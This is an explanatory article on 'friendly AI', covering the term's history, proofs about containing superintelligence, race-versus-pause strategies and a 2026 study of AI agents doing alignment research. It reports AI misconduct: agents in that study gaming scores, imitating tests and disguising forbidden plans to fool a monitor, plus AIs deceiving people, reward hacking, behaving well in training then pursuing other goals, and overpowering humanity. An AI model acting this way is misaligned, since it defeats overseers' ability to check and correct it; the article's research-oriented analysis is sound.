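# Friendly AI: how doubts about whether it can be built, and by whom, shape the choice to race, pause or cooperate

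## What is a friendly AI, and why does wanting one not settle how to get it?

A friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals and conduct reliably benefit humanity. Nobody has built one. The term is about 25 years old, and most researchers now say "aligned superintelligence" instead, but both terms express the hope that machines which outthink people will also be good for them. Few people object to that hope, but there is disagreement about whether anyone knows how to fulfil it, whom the world should let try, and how fast they should proceed.

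### The phrase and the words around it

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase "friendly AI" while working at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In April 2001 he told a mailing list, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that a "small subpaper" had taken him eight months and outgrown the work it was meant to serve. A short introduction in May, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), described an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The book-length version in June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), applied the term to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far it advances beyond that point.

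He meant outward behaviour, not a particular design such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out every method that depends on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because such a method works only until the AI outgrows it. He relied on ordinary judgement to define what counts as friendly: the AI does what you ask as long as doing so hurts nobody else, and it causes no involuntary pain or death. He argued that if 95% of people agree it would be bad for an AI to wipe out the species, the programmers have at least one definite goal, whether or not they can achieve it.

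The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. MIRI (2024) adds that these tasks include economic, scientific and military ones, which is why the subject is political as well as technical. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of MIRI says he thinks the gap is more like that between an average person and a mouse or an ant, and that comparisons with Einstein understate it.

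The usual explanation of how an AI could get that far ahead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next generation of AI systems, in the extreme case without human involvement. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Nick Bostrom, who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describe the mechanism in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). Once an AI is as good as its makers at designing AI, each improvement also makes it better at producing the next one. They add a second route to a sudden change, which they call computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence arrives late, after years of falling hardware prices, its owners could immediately run huge numbers of copies, perhaps at thousands of times human speed. Either way, people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake.

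The mistake they fear most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them. This could happen without malice, because staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. Even a machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would have a use for the resources people live on and a reason to stop people from interfering. Muehlhauser and Bostrom doubt that humans could negotiate with such a machine any better than chimpanzees can negotiate with humans.

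A power grab is a different disaster, in which the AI obeys its controllers and they use it to dominate everyone else. A laboratory that eliminated every risk of losing control of its AI would make a power grab easier.

That possibility explains why the later change of vocabulary matters. In 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading textbook on AI, began to write about the "value alignment problem". According to a recollection from MIRI's side in the LessWrong forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Russell suggested the term to MIRI that year, and MIRI dropped the word "value" so that nobody would think learning human values was the whole problem. According to another LessWrong post, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, Yudkowsky adopted "alignment" in 2015, the researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016, and a newsletter and a dedicated forum made it standard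 in 2018.

Alignment came to mean something narrower than friendliness. In the broad sense, it is the work of making an AI system pursue what people mean it to pursue. Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), defined "intent alignment" as the property that your AI is trying to do what you want it to do. Because this definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, an aligned AI can still make mistakes. In his essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its user wants apples counts as aligned even if the user wanted something else, and an aligned AI can make moral errors too. Intent alignment is also a relation between an AI and whoever directs it, whereas friendliness is a relation between an AI and humanity, so an AI perfectly loyal to a dictator would be aligned but not friendly.

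### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for building a friendly AI tend to contain three claims:

1. A friendly AI would be good if it existed.
2. People can build one.
3. These particular people should build it now.

The first claim does not imply the second, and the two together do not imply the third. The third also combines several claims, because it specifies a builder and a date. A builder is whoever would make the system and hold power over it, whether a research group, a company, a state or a coalition. A builder's trustworthiness combines its competence, intentions, incentives and accountability, and a builder can have some of these without the others.

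Two people can agree that a friendly AI would be the best thing people ever made and still disagree about how to get one. Suppose Ruth gives the leading laboratory a 60% chance of making its system friendly. She wants it to hurry, because she expects that if it holds back, a careless rival will finish first, with a 10% chance of making its own system friendly. Omar gives the leading laboratory a 5% chance and thinks governments could hold everybody back until the odds improve, so he wants a ban. Even if Ruth persuaded him that the chance was 60%, he might still want the ban, because he does not want the laboratory's owners to control the system.

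Yudkowsky has been on both sides of this argument. In 2001 he held all three claims. He opposed regulation, and he also opposed "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. He argued that humanity was not united enough to do this, so noncompliant states or factions would develop the technologies later and with less care. In his illustrative example, people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding the danger altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, about 86% overall, to a plan that openly accepts a 20% risk. He proposed choosing a preferred technology and accelerating it, and the Singularity Institute had its own friendly AI project.

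He now wants the opposite policy. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write that it would be a "great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Yudkowsky adds that he spent several years trying to hasten AI before he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". He still wants such minds to be created, but no longer soon. MIRI now expects human extinction by default unless governments halt development, and its research leadership puts the probability at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

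People who agree on much else can also disagree about method. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003) replies to Bill Hibbard, who also wanted safe AI but thought SIAI had made a fundamental error in neglecting the political process.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom were more careful than the Yudkowsky of 2001. They called encoding human values challenging, "but it may be possible", made the benefits conditional on success, and asked for research and outreach, not for a particular team to start building. In *Aligned to whom?*, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and advise world leaders to separate the question of whether to rush from the question of what to do with a safe superintelligence. Their candidate answer to the second question is humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would converge on wanting if they knew more. But they think discussing it now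 makes superintelligence look like a prize, which invites a race. Their advice is sound only if they are right that nobody can yet aim such a system. If somebody soon can, it becomes urgent to decide whose aims the system serves.

### Four senses of "feasible"

The second claim is also ambiguous. Feasibility is broadly the question of whether people can build a friendly AI and show that it is friendly, in principle and in the time available. Writers who call the project feasible or hopeless may mean any of four things.

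The weakest claim is that a friendly AI is logically possible. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that intelligence and motivation vary independently, since skill at finding means can serve any end. If so, a benevolent superintelligence is not a contradiction. But the same premise implies that a machine would not become kind just by becoming clever enough, so the argument doesn't show how to build a friendly one.

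A stronger claim is that humans could build a friendly AI if they had unlimited time. Even very pessimistic writers can grant this. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that the book predicts everyone will die if a superintelligence is made with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding. A ban based on this prediction would mean waiting, perhaps for a very long time, rather than giving up for good.

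A third meaning is that careful people could succeed before a careless rival does, since builders in a race don't have unlimited time. In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about this. He expected friendliness to take at least ten times less programming effort than the rest of the AI, so a team that skipped it would save little. But he thought that with a great surplus of computing power, cruder methods such as directed evolution would work too. Friendliness would then take most of the effort, and teams that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive that with ten first-rank projects, "but not a hundred". Muehlhauser and Bostrom likewise warn that a team that safely confines its AI has only gained time if others are close behind and less cautious. Feasibility in this sense depends as much on how many rivals there are and what restrains them as on the technology, so a treaty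 could change it without any technical discovery.

Finally, people may mean that someone could check the system's friendliness before its release. A builder might make a friendly system without being able to prove it, or an unfriendly one that passes every test. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could write a law that would both guarantee a friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. He compared the attempt to a law requiring modular code, which is code divided into cleanly separated parts. A programmer who does not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. He thought that informed colleagues could still judge a project, using design features and test problems among other things. Their judgment may be enough for a research community whose members trust one another, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether to license a company, or to one state monitoring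 another.

In 2001, Yudkowsky therefore said yes to the first three senses and no to much of the fourth. Demanding proof of safety before release depends on the fourth sense, while a plan to win a race depends on the third.

### Would kindness be enough?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, challenges the first claim. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made in 1970 about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Most worried researchers try to make AI more likely to treat us well, but Sparrow objects to our being pets at all.

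He borrows his account of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the republican tradition in political thought. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people it affects, as they judge those interests. Domination therefore does not require actual interference. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still dominated, because the master could give one.

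The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence. People who worry about one assume that humans could not check its power. Only its lack of desire to harm them would then protect them, so they could live as they pleased only as long as it let them, and they would have every reason to keep it happy. Sparrow considers the suggestion that the AI might consult people first and act as their executive. He answers that a government's power is compatible with liberty only if citizens can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even an AI guaranteed never to want to hurt people would still have the power to do so. He concludes that research which risks producing a superintelligence should stop.

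Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this in 2001, when he wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". He also held that if no single entity could be trusted with power, friendliness would require many independent civilisations. This does little to answer Sparrow, because the AI would decide whether to hold back, and Pettit objects to such power even when its owner declines to use it.

A better reply is to accept Pettit's account and argue that an AI, like a government, might be "forced" to track people's interests. Elections and courts force a government to do this. An AI's construction might do the same if it left the machine unable to act against people's interests, or if it left people with a working means of refusing and correcting what the machine does. Its power would then not be arbitrary. Sparrow partly concedes this, writing that human freedom would survive if a friendly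 AI *could not* act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he warns that fixed motives would make permanent any mistake about what people's interests are. These are serious doubts about what people can build, but they do not show that every superintelligence would be a master.

The first claim survives this exchange in a stricter form, in which a friendly AI worth having must be benevolent and also leave people an effective power to say no. Sparrow allows that some circumstances might justify accepting the position of a pet, though he calls the prospect a threat rather than a promise. Many people would accept that position if the realistic alternative were an unfriendly machine from a careless builder.

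### Four strategies

Proposals for what to do about all this fall into four broad families, which their advocates often combine.

- Racing means developing as fast as possible in order to arrive before rivals, on the bet that one's own side is likelier to make the system friendly and safer to trust with it.
- Stopping, or pausing, means halting the development of more capable systems for a set time or until a condition is met, such as a demonstration of safety.
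- Slowing, or pacing, means continuing at a deliberately limited speed, for instance with a waiting period, a fixed time during which developers may not use a new model to make more capable ones.
- Agreeing with rivals means that companies or states accept common limits and rely on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep their word.

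## Can a superintelligent AI be made friendly at all?

A proof that nobody can make a superintelligence friendly would settle much of the argument over whether to race, pause or cooperate, since there would be no reason to race. Several researchers have offered such proofs. The best known is sound, but it concerns what a checking procedure can do, and it rules out fewer ways of building a friendly AI than its publicity suggested. Some informal arguments are harder to answer. They concern how much people can learn about a dangerous machine while there is still time to act on what they learn.

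### From the halting problem to the harming problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the checker predicts a stop and stopping if it predicts a loop. The checker would be wrong either way. People can still work out whether many particular programs halt, but no single method works for every program.

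The proof about harm borrows this result:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker, which reads any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program T whose halting is in question. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone, and then does something definitely harmful.
3. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts.
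4. Anyone could therefore find out whether T halts by asking the harm checker about HaltHarm. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control program that blocks a machine's action if it would harm people and allows it otherwise. This program needs a harm checker to tell the two cases apart. They also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every possible program, takes in data as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one way of hurting people. Under these assumptions, no single algorithm can contain such a machine in every case.

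The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is more modest than the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Programmers face other undecidable problems, such as verifying source code, and make progress by accepting approximate answers. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the same approach might, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero. They also point out that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but that doubt doesn't rest on the theorem.

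### Building only what someone can check

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while builders study particular programs they have chosen. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have formally verified a working operating system.

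Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that formal verification works only on highly restricted programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not be one of them. But nobody has shown that curing a disease requires the ability to run every possible program. CSER argues that designers could build an AI that never executes arbitrary subroutines. It adds that even a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but chooses what to work on for reasons. CSER's argument is logically stronger, but it concedes that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

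The proof has another gap in its definition of containment, which requires the control program to allow everything harmless. Without that requirement, a cautious checker could approve only what it can prove safe. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would refuse many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and tractably. The cautious checker gives up completeness. He also addresses the objection that Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers because their memory is finite. A checker that had to cover every finite hardware configuration would run into a different theorem, proved by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot.

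Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no verifier can handle every AI and propose building safe ones from the ground up. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and with ways of combining them that preserve it. Any system built this way also has the property, so there are infinitely many provably aligned systems, even though many others can't be proved either aligned or misaligned.

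An ordinary neural network is a promising component because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps, and so always finishes. In principle one could test it on every possible input, but even a 300-bit input, about 38 letters of text, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a "judge" program that inspects each output. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless dummy, so it never emits a rejected output, however bad the network is.

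The trouble is that they assume the judge. It would have to recognise harm, and if the output were a million lines of code or the design of a new organism, that would mean predicting what the thing would do in the world. Loops cause more trouble. An AI agent calls its model again and again and decides for itself when to stop, so the agent may never halt even though each call does, and a guarantee about single outputs says little about what they add up to. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a hard limit on the number of steps, or with a goal that makes continuing ever more expensive:

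U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching a state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. They note that a system that always halts isn't necessarily aligned. Halting makes it possible in principle to determine whether the system is aligned, though this might take an absurd amount of computation. Today's methods, which train a model on human preferences or on a written set of principles, offer no such guarantee.

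Other recent papers make stronger claims. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) calls AI-assisted alignment research and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, "self-defeating". It also claims that recursive self-improvement is mathematically impossible, which would remove one of the main reasons for worry. A theorem with such broad implications needs independent checking before anyone relies on it. So does *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which claims that computational complexity is a barrier to alignment, and whose author used language models to help develop the formal proofs.

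*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines a narrower and more useful case, in which training makes bad outputs rarer but none of them impossible, and filters with limited computing power screen the results. Most deployed systems work this way, and Melo's judge would have the same limits if it had to keep up with a far more capable model.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will be irreducibly unpredictable. It accepts this unpredictability and proposes a balanced population of competing agents in which none can become dominant, as PsyPost's *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help* explains. This avoids having to verify any single agent, but it would protect people only as long as the agents had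 nothing to gain by combining against them.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the problem goes well beyond checking. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control with the example of a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and finds a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and drives to the gym, because it predicts that exercise would benefit the passenger. People decide less as the car does more to protect them from their own bad orders, and Yampolskiy concludes that they must trade safety against control.

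He also offers a paradox in which a perfectly obedient AI is given the order "Disobey!" and fails whatever it does. The proof is valid but establishes very little, since nobody needs a machine that can carry out self-contradictory orders. Haider similarly argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control, defined as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. That is probably right, but it leaves open whether less than complete control would be enough.

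The stronger argument is that control would have to be permanent. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes Yampolskiy's version from a podcast interview, labeling each premise as a fact, a definition, a causal claim or a forecast. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves and will meet malicious people, and an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. Guaranteeing permanent safety would therefore be like writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, which nobody has ever done. Formal verification gets close to certainty but doesn't reach it. A self-modifying system could also store part of its code outside itself, so inspecting the program would not reveal everything it might do.

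Little of this argument is proven. Turing's theorem, and Rice's extension of it to every non-trivial question about what programs do, support the claim that no general checker exists. The rest relies on a forecast, the poor record of complex software, and an analogy to perpetual motion machines. The analogy is the weakest part, because physics rules out all such machines, while computability theory still allows proofs about many individual programs. Requiring zero bugs is also stricter than necessary, since most bugs don't kill anyone.

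A better version of the argument survives these objections. Small risks add up when there is no second chance. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of going fatally wrong each year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. Bringing that down to 1% would require a yearly risk of around one in ten thousand. A system that keeps changing must therefore become very safe quickly and stay that way. Gumbau Mezquita also finds mathematical limits on verifying that a certified safety property persists once a system can modify itself. But these are limits on guarantees, and a system without a guarantee might still be safe. This distinction is easy to overlook. Yampolskiy (2022) claims in the abstract of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI cannot be "fully controlled", while Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen claim in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a summary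 for the forum LessWrong, that humans cannot control a self-improving AI at all.

### Friendly to people who disagree

Melo's judge would need a standard of good behaviour, and people disagree about what that should be. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide what a superintelligence should do first:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cure diseases | Restore forests | Explore space |
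| Ben | Restore forests | Explore space | Cure diseases |
| Chloe | Explore space | Cure diseases | Restore forests |

Two of the three people prefer curing diseases to restoring forests, two prefer restoring forests to exploring space, and two prefer exploring space to curing diseases. The majority's preferences are circular, although each person's own ranking is consistent. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. If they vote first between diseases and forests, and then between the winner and space, space exploration wins. If they vote first between forests and space, and then between the winner and diseases, curing diseases wins.

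The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule, majority voting or otherwise, can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions that sound hard to refuse. The group must prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person may dictate the result. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) places this theorem beside the halting problem among the outer limits of reason, though only as an analogy. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* cites a 2025 result by Qiu that extends the difficulty to AI by showing that, under realistic constraints on learning, no mechanism for combining preferences satisfies natural axioms of fairness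 and independence.

A friendly AI can't simply serve everyone's values, because somebody has to choose how to combine them, and reasonable rules for doing so produce different results. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" rests on the hope that people would agree if they knew more, so it avoids this problem only to the extent that they would.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out friendliness in a more modest sense. Its conditions require a rule to follow any unanimous preference, so if everyone ranks human extinction below ordinary life, every acceptable rule does too. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, so a rule that took account of how strongly people care could escape it, although someone would have to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. And a friendly AI need not rank everything, because it could leave contested questions to politics.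 The theorem applies to parliaments too, and people put up with their decisions partly because they can change them later.

### Is an AI dangerous unless someone proves otherwise?

An AI might be friendly even if nobody can prove it. How much the lack of proof matters depends on what an unproven AI would probably be like, which Yudkowsky and the AI developer Ben Goertzel have argued about for a quarter of a century. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in New York in 2000, hoping to persuade the company to stop trying to build a general AI, or at least to think very hard about safety.

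Ten years later, Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, called the Institute's view the "Scary Idea" and complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for it. In his reconstruction, an advanced AI built without a provably friendly architecture will probably improve itself very suddenly and become superhuman. It will probably also belong to the vast majority of possible minds, which don't fit complex and fragile human values well enough to keep humans happy, or to keep them around at all. Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises.

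One premise looks weak, because the argument treats an AI's goals as if they were picked at random from all possible goals, and developers don't choose them that way. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) makes a similar criticism of mathematical models in which AI agents resist human interference. Most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, but developers can substantially influence which goals a system ends up with. Their influence still falls well short of control. The same report describes AI systems that learned, without being prompted, to create false beliefs in others because doing so was useful.

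Readers on LessWrong debated whether intelligence might itself make an AI kind. One argued that beyond a certain level intelligence requires empathy, because a mind without it would miss the long-run gains from cooperation. Another asked how much empathy this reader had for an *E. coli* bacterium. A third cited comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains from trading with someone worse, since nobody has time to do everything. This drew strong replies that trade has to take fewer resources than doing the job oneself, and that the principle assumes neither party can turn the other into something more useful. A superintelligence might do better by using people's atoms to make faster machines. Self-interest is therefore a poor reason to expect kindness, and people would have to rely on the goals the builders managed to give the machine. Goertzel's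 objection works well against the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the builders' aim is good enough.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give a reason to think that a superintelligent AI won't be made friendly, at least on the first attempt. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect anyone to get the retries.

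In their book, he and Soares divide the future into the time before and the time after some AI system becomes strong enough to win a conflict with humanity. Before that point, AI systems are too weak to defeat correction, so engineers can survive their mistakes and learn from them. After it, one serious mistake would be the last. Engineers therefore have to do all their testing on weaker systems, but their methods must work the first time on a stronger one. Space probes pose a similar problem, because engineers can test them for years on the ground but cannot repair them after launch.

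Success with weaker systems may not carry over to a superintelligent one, because the tests differ from the real case in the way that matters most, which is whether people can correct the AI. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well, since it would otherwise be corrected, but a strong one has no such reason. Melo and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a model does what its developers want throughout training and then pursues a different objective in deployment.

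Paul Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often slides between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Readers quote this complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where some reply that it doesn't fit what he claims there. The distinction matters either way, because space probes sometimes work the first time when engineers have tested the parts and understand the conditions the probe will meet. The first-try argument is strong if good behaviour in weak systems is almost no evidence of how strong ones will behave, and much weaker if researchers can learn to detect bad goals directly.

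People may never have to face a "first critical try" at aligning AI. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the idea to the first time, if there is one, that AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to overpower humanity. People would avoid this if they could keep every AI, and every group of AIs acting together, below that level of power. Whether they can depends on politics as well as technology.

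According to a December 2025 review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world, object that a book with such a title should be full of evidence. They have a point, because the argument explains why a failure would be final but doesn't establish how probable failure is. Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants an international ban, infers that probability from present methods. He argues in Persuasion that developers grow their systems from data without knowing how they work, and that no technical solution is "in sight". This is a plausible case against building a superintelligence soon, though a new discovery could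 weaken it.

### Getting there in steps

Many researchers hope to align a superintelligent AI in stages. People would first align an AI only slightly more capable than the ones they already understand. That AI would help them inspect and correct a somewhat stronger one, which would help with the next, and so on. Unaided humans would never have to judge a mind far beyond their own. The plan is attractive because checking work is often easier than doing it, and because AI helpers could do years of alignment research in a much shorter time. Laboratories have already begun experimenting with automated alignment researchers.

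The main objection is that each generation may pass its errors on to the next. Yampolskiy quotes earlier warnings that errors could build up over many rounds of self-modification. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving friendliness, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving 50 handovers and a 37% chance of surviving 100. Those figures assume that nobody ever repairs an error. A friendly AI would try to find and fix its successor's flaws, which could make friendliness more secure over time. An unfriendly AI that could recognise its own flaws would try to hide them and pass them on. The plan therefore depends heavily on the first few generations being friendly, while people can still check them without much help. It also depends on the AIs that help with later checks not sharing the blind spots of the systems they inspect, which is a real worry if developers train both in the same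 way.

The steps do not remove the critical try, because some generation will still be the first that could stop people from correcting it. But that generation would closely resemble the previous one, which people had been able to test, and the closer the resemblance, the more useful those tests are. A sudden jump in ability would undermine this, as would a builder who skipped checks to stay ahead of a rival.

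### Which kind of feasibility is in doubt

None of these arguments shows that a friendly superintelligence is logically impossible. Arrow's theorem rules out only a superintelligence that combines everyone's values by a rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions, and the order to disobey rules out only one that obeys every command. Yampolskiy's argument is about what humans could build with unlimited time, and he bases his conclusion on an analogy and the history of software.

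The halting-problem argument concerns only whether a system can be checked before its release. It rules out a checker that works for every system. Melo's answer works for systems designed to be checkable, but it needs a judge that nobody yet knows how to write. The dispute between Goertzel and Yudkowsky, the one-critical-try argument and the hope of proceeding in steps are mainly about whether careful people could succeed before a careless rival, and no theorem supports either side on that question.

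## How near is anyone to knowing how, and what do experts expect?

Nobody has proved whether careful people could make a superintelligence friendly in time, so people have to judge from experiments on current systems, accidents and expert opinion. AI systems can already find training methods that make other AI systems lie less, flatter less and resist manipulation better. But this works for faults that people know how to measure, and nobody has shown that it would work for a machine more capable than everyone checking it. Researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster range from under 10% to 70%.

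### Automating the repair of known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports one of the year's more encouraging results. The researchers tested whether AI agents can do part of alignment research by themselves. Their agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten faults in much smaller models. Two of the three researchers did the work at Anthropic.

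Four of the faults concern honesty: agreeing with a user's false belief, stating a falsehood despite having learned the truth, making claims that a source doesn't support, and presenting a guess as certain. Two concern people who misuse or hijack a model by disguising a harmful request or hiding instructions in a document the model will read. The others are social bias, leaking private information, seeking power without good reason, and reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants.

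Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, write it up and train the small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted its score and code to a forum that the others could read. The agents knew which tests they had to improve on but never saw the test questions, and they could not have the small model copy answers from a stronger one.

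The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model is truthful on 40% of the questions before training and 70% afterwards, training has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. That mean is zero if any result is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by specialising. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

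For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on an extra test that the agents had not been told about. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that tests a model in adversarial, multi-turn conversations. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

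Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

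This comparison favors the agents. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both helped and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. But the evidence supports their conclusion that agents can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't match, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a human researcher, and that people can then refine them.

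A second experiment comes closer to the plan of aligning a superintelligence in steps. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The corrected version scored 65% for alignment under Petri, against 72% for the released version, and the correction needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the step was tiny, because the two models are almost equally capable (they score 156 and 158 on a widely used index) and the early version had already received some training in good behaviour. The result also covers only the same ten faults.

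In 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, a monitor caught an agent cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% includes only the cheating that one copy of the model noticed in another. They add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

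### Faults that nobody has a test for

An automated researcher needs a score it can try to improve. If a fault first appears in a more capable model, there is no test for it, so the researcher has nothing to work on. Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways their approach could fail. Some faults may also show up only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each trial take far longer than half an hour. In that case, Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The first version of their paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate.

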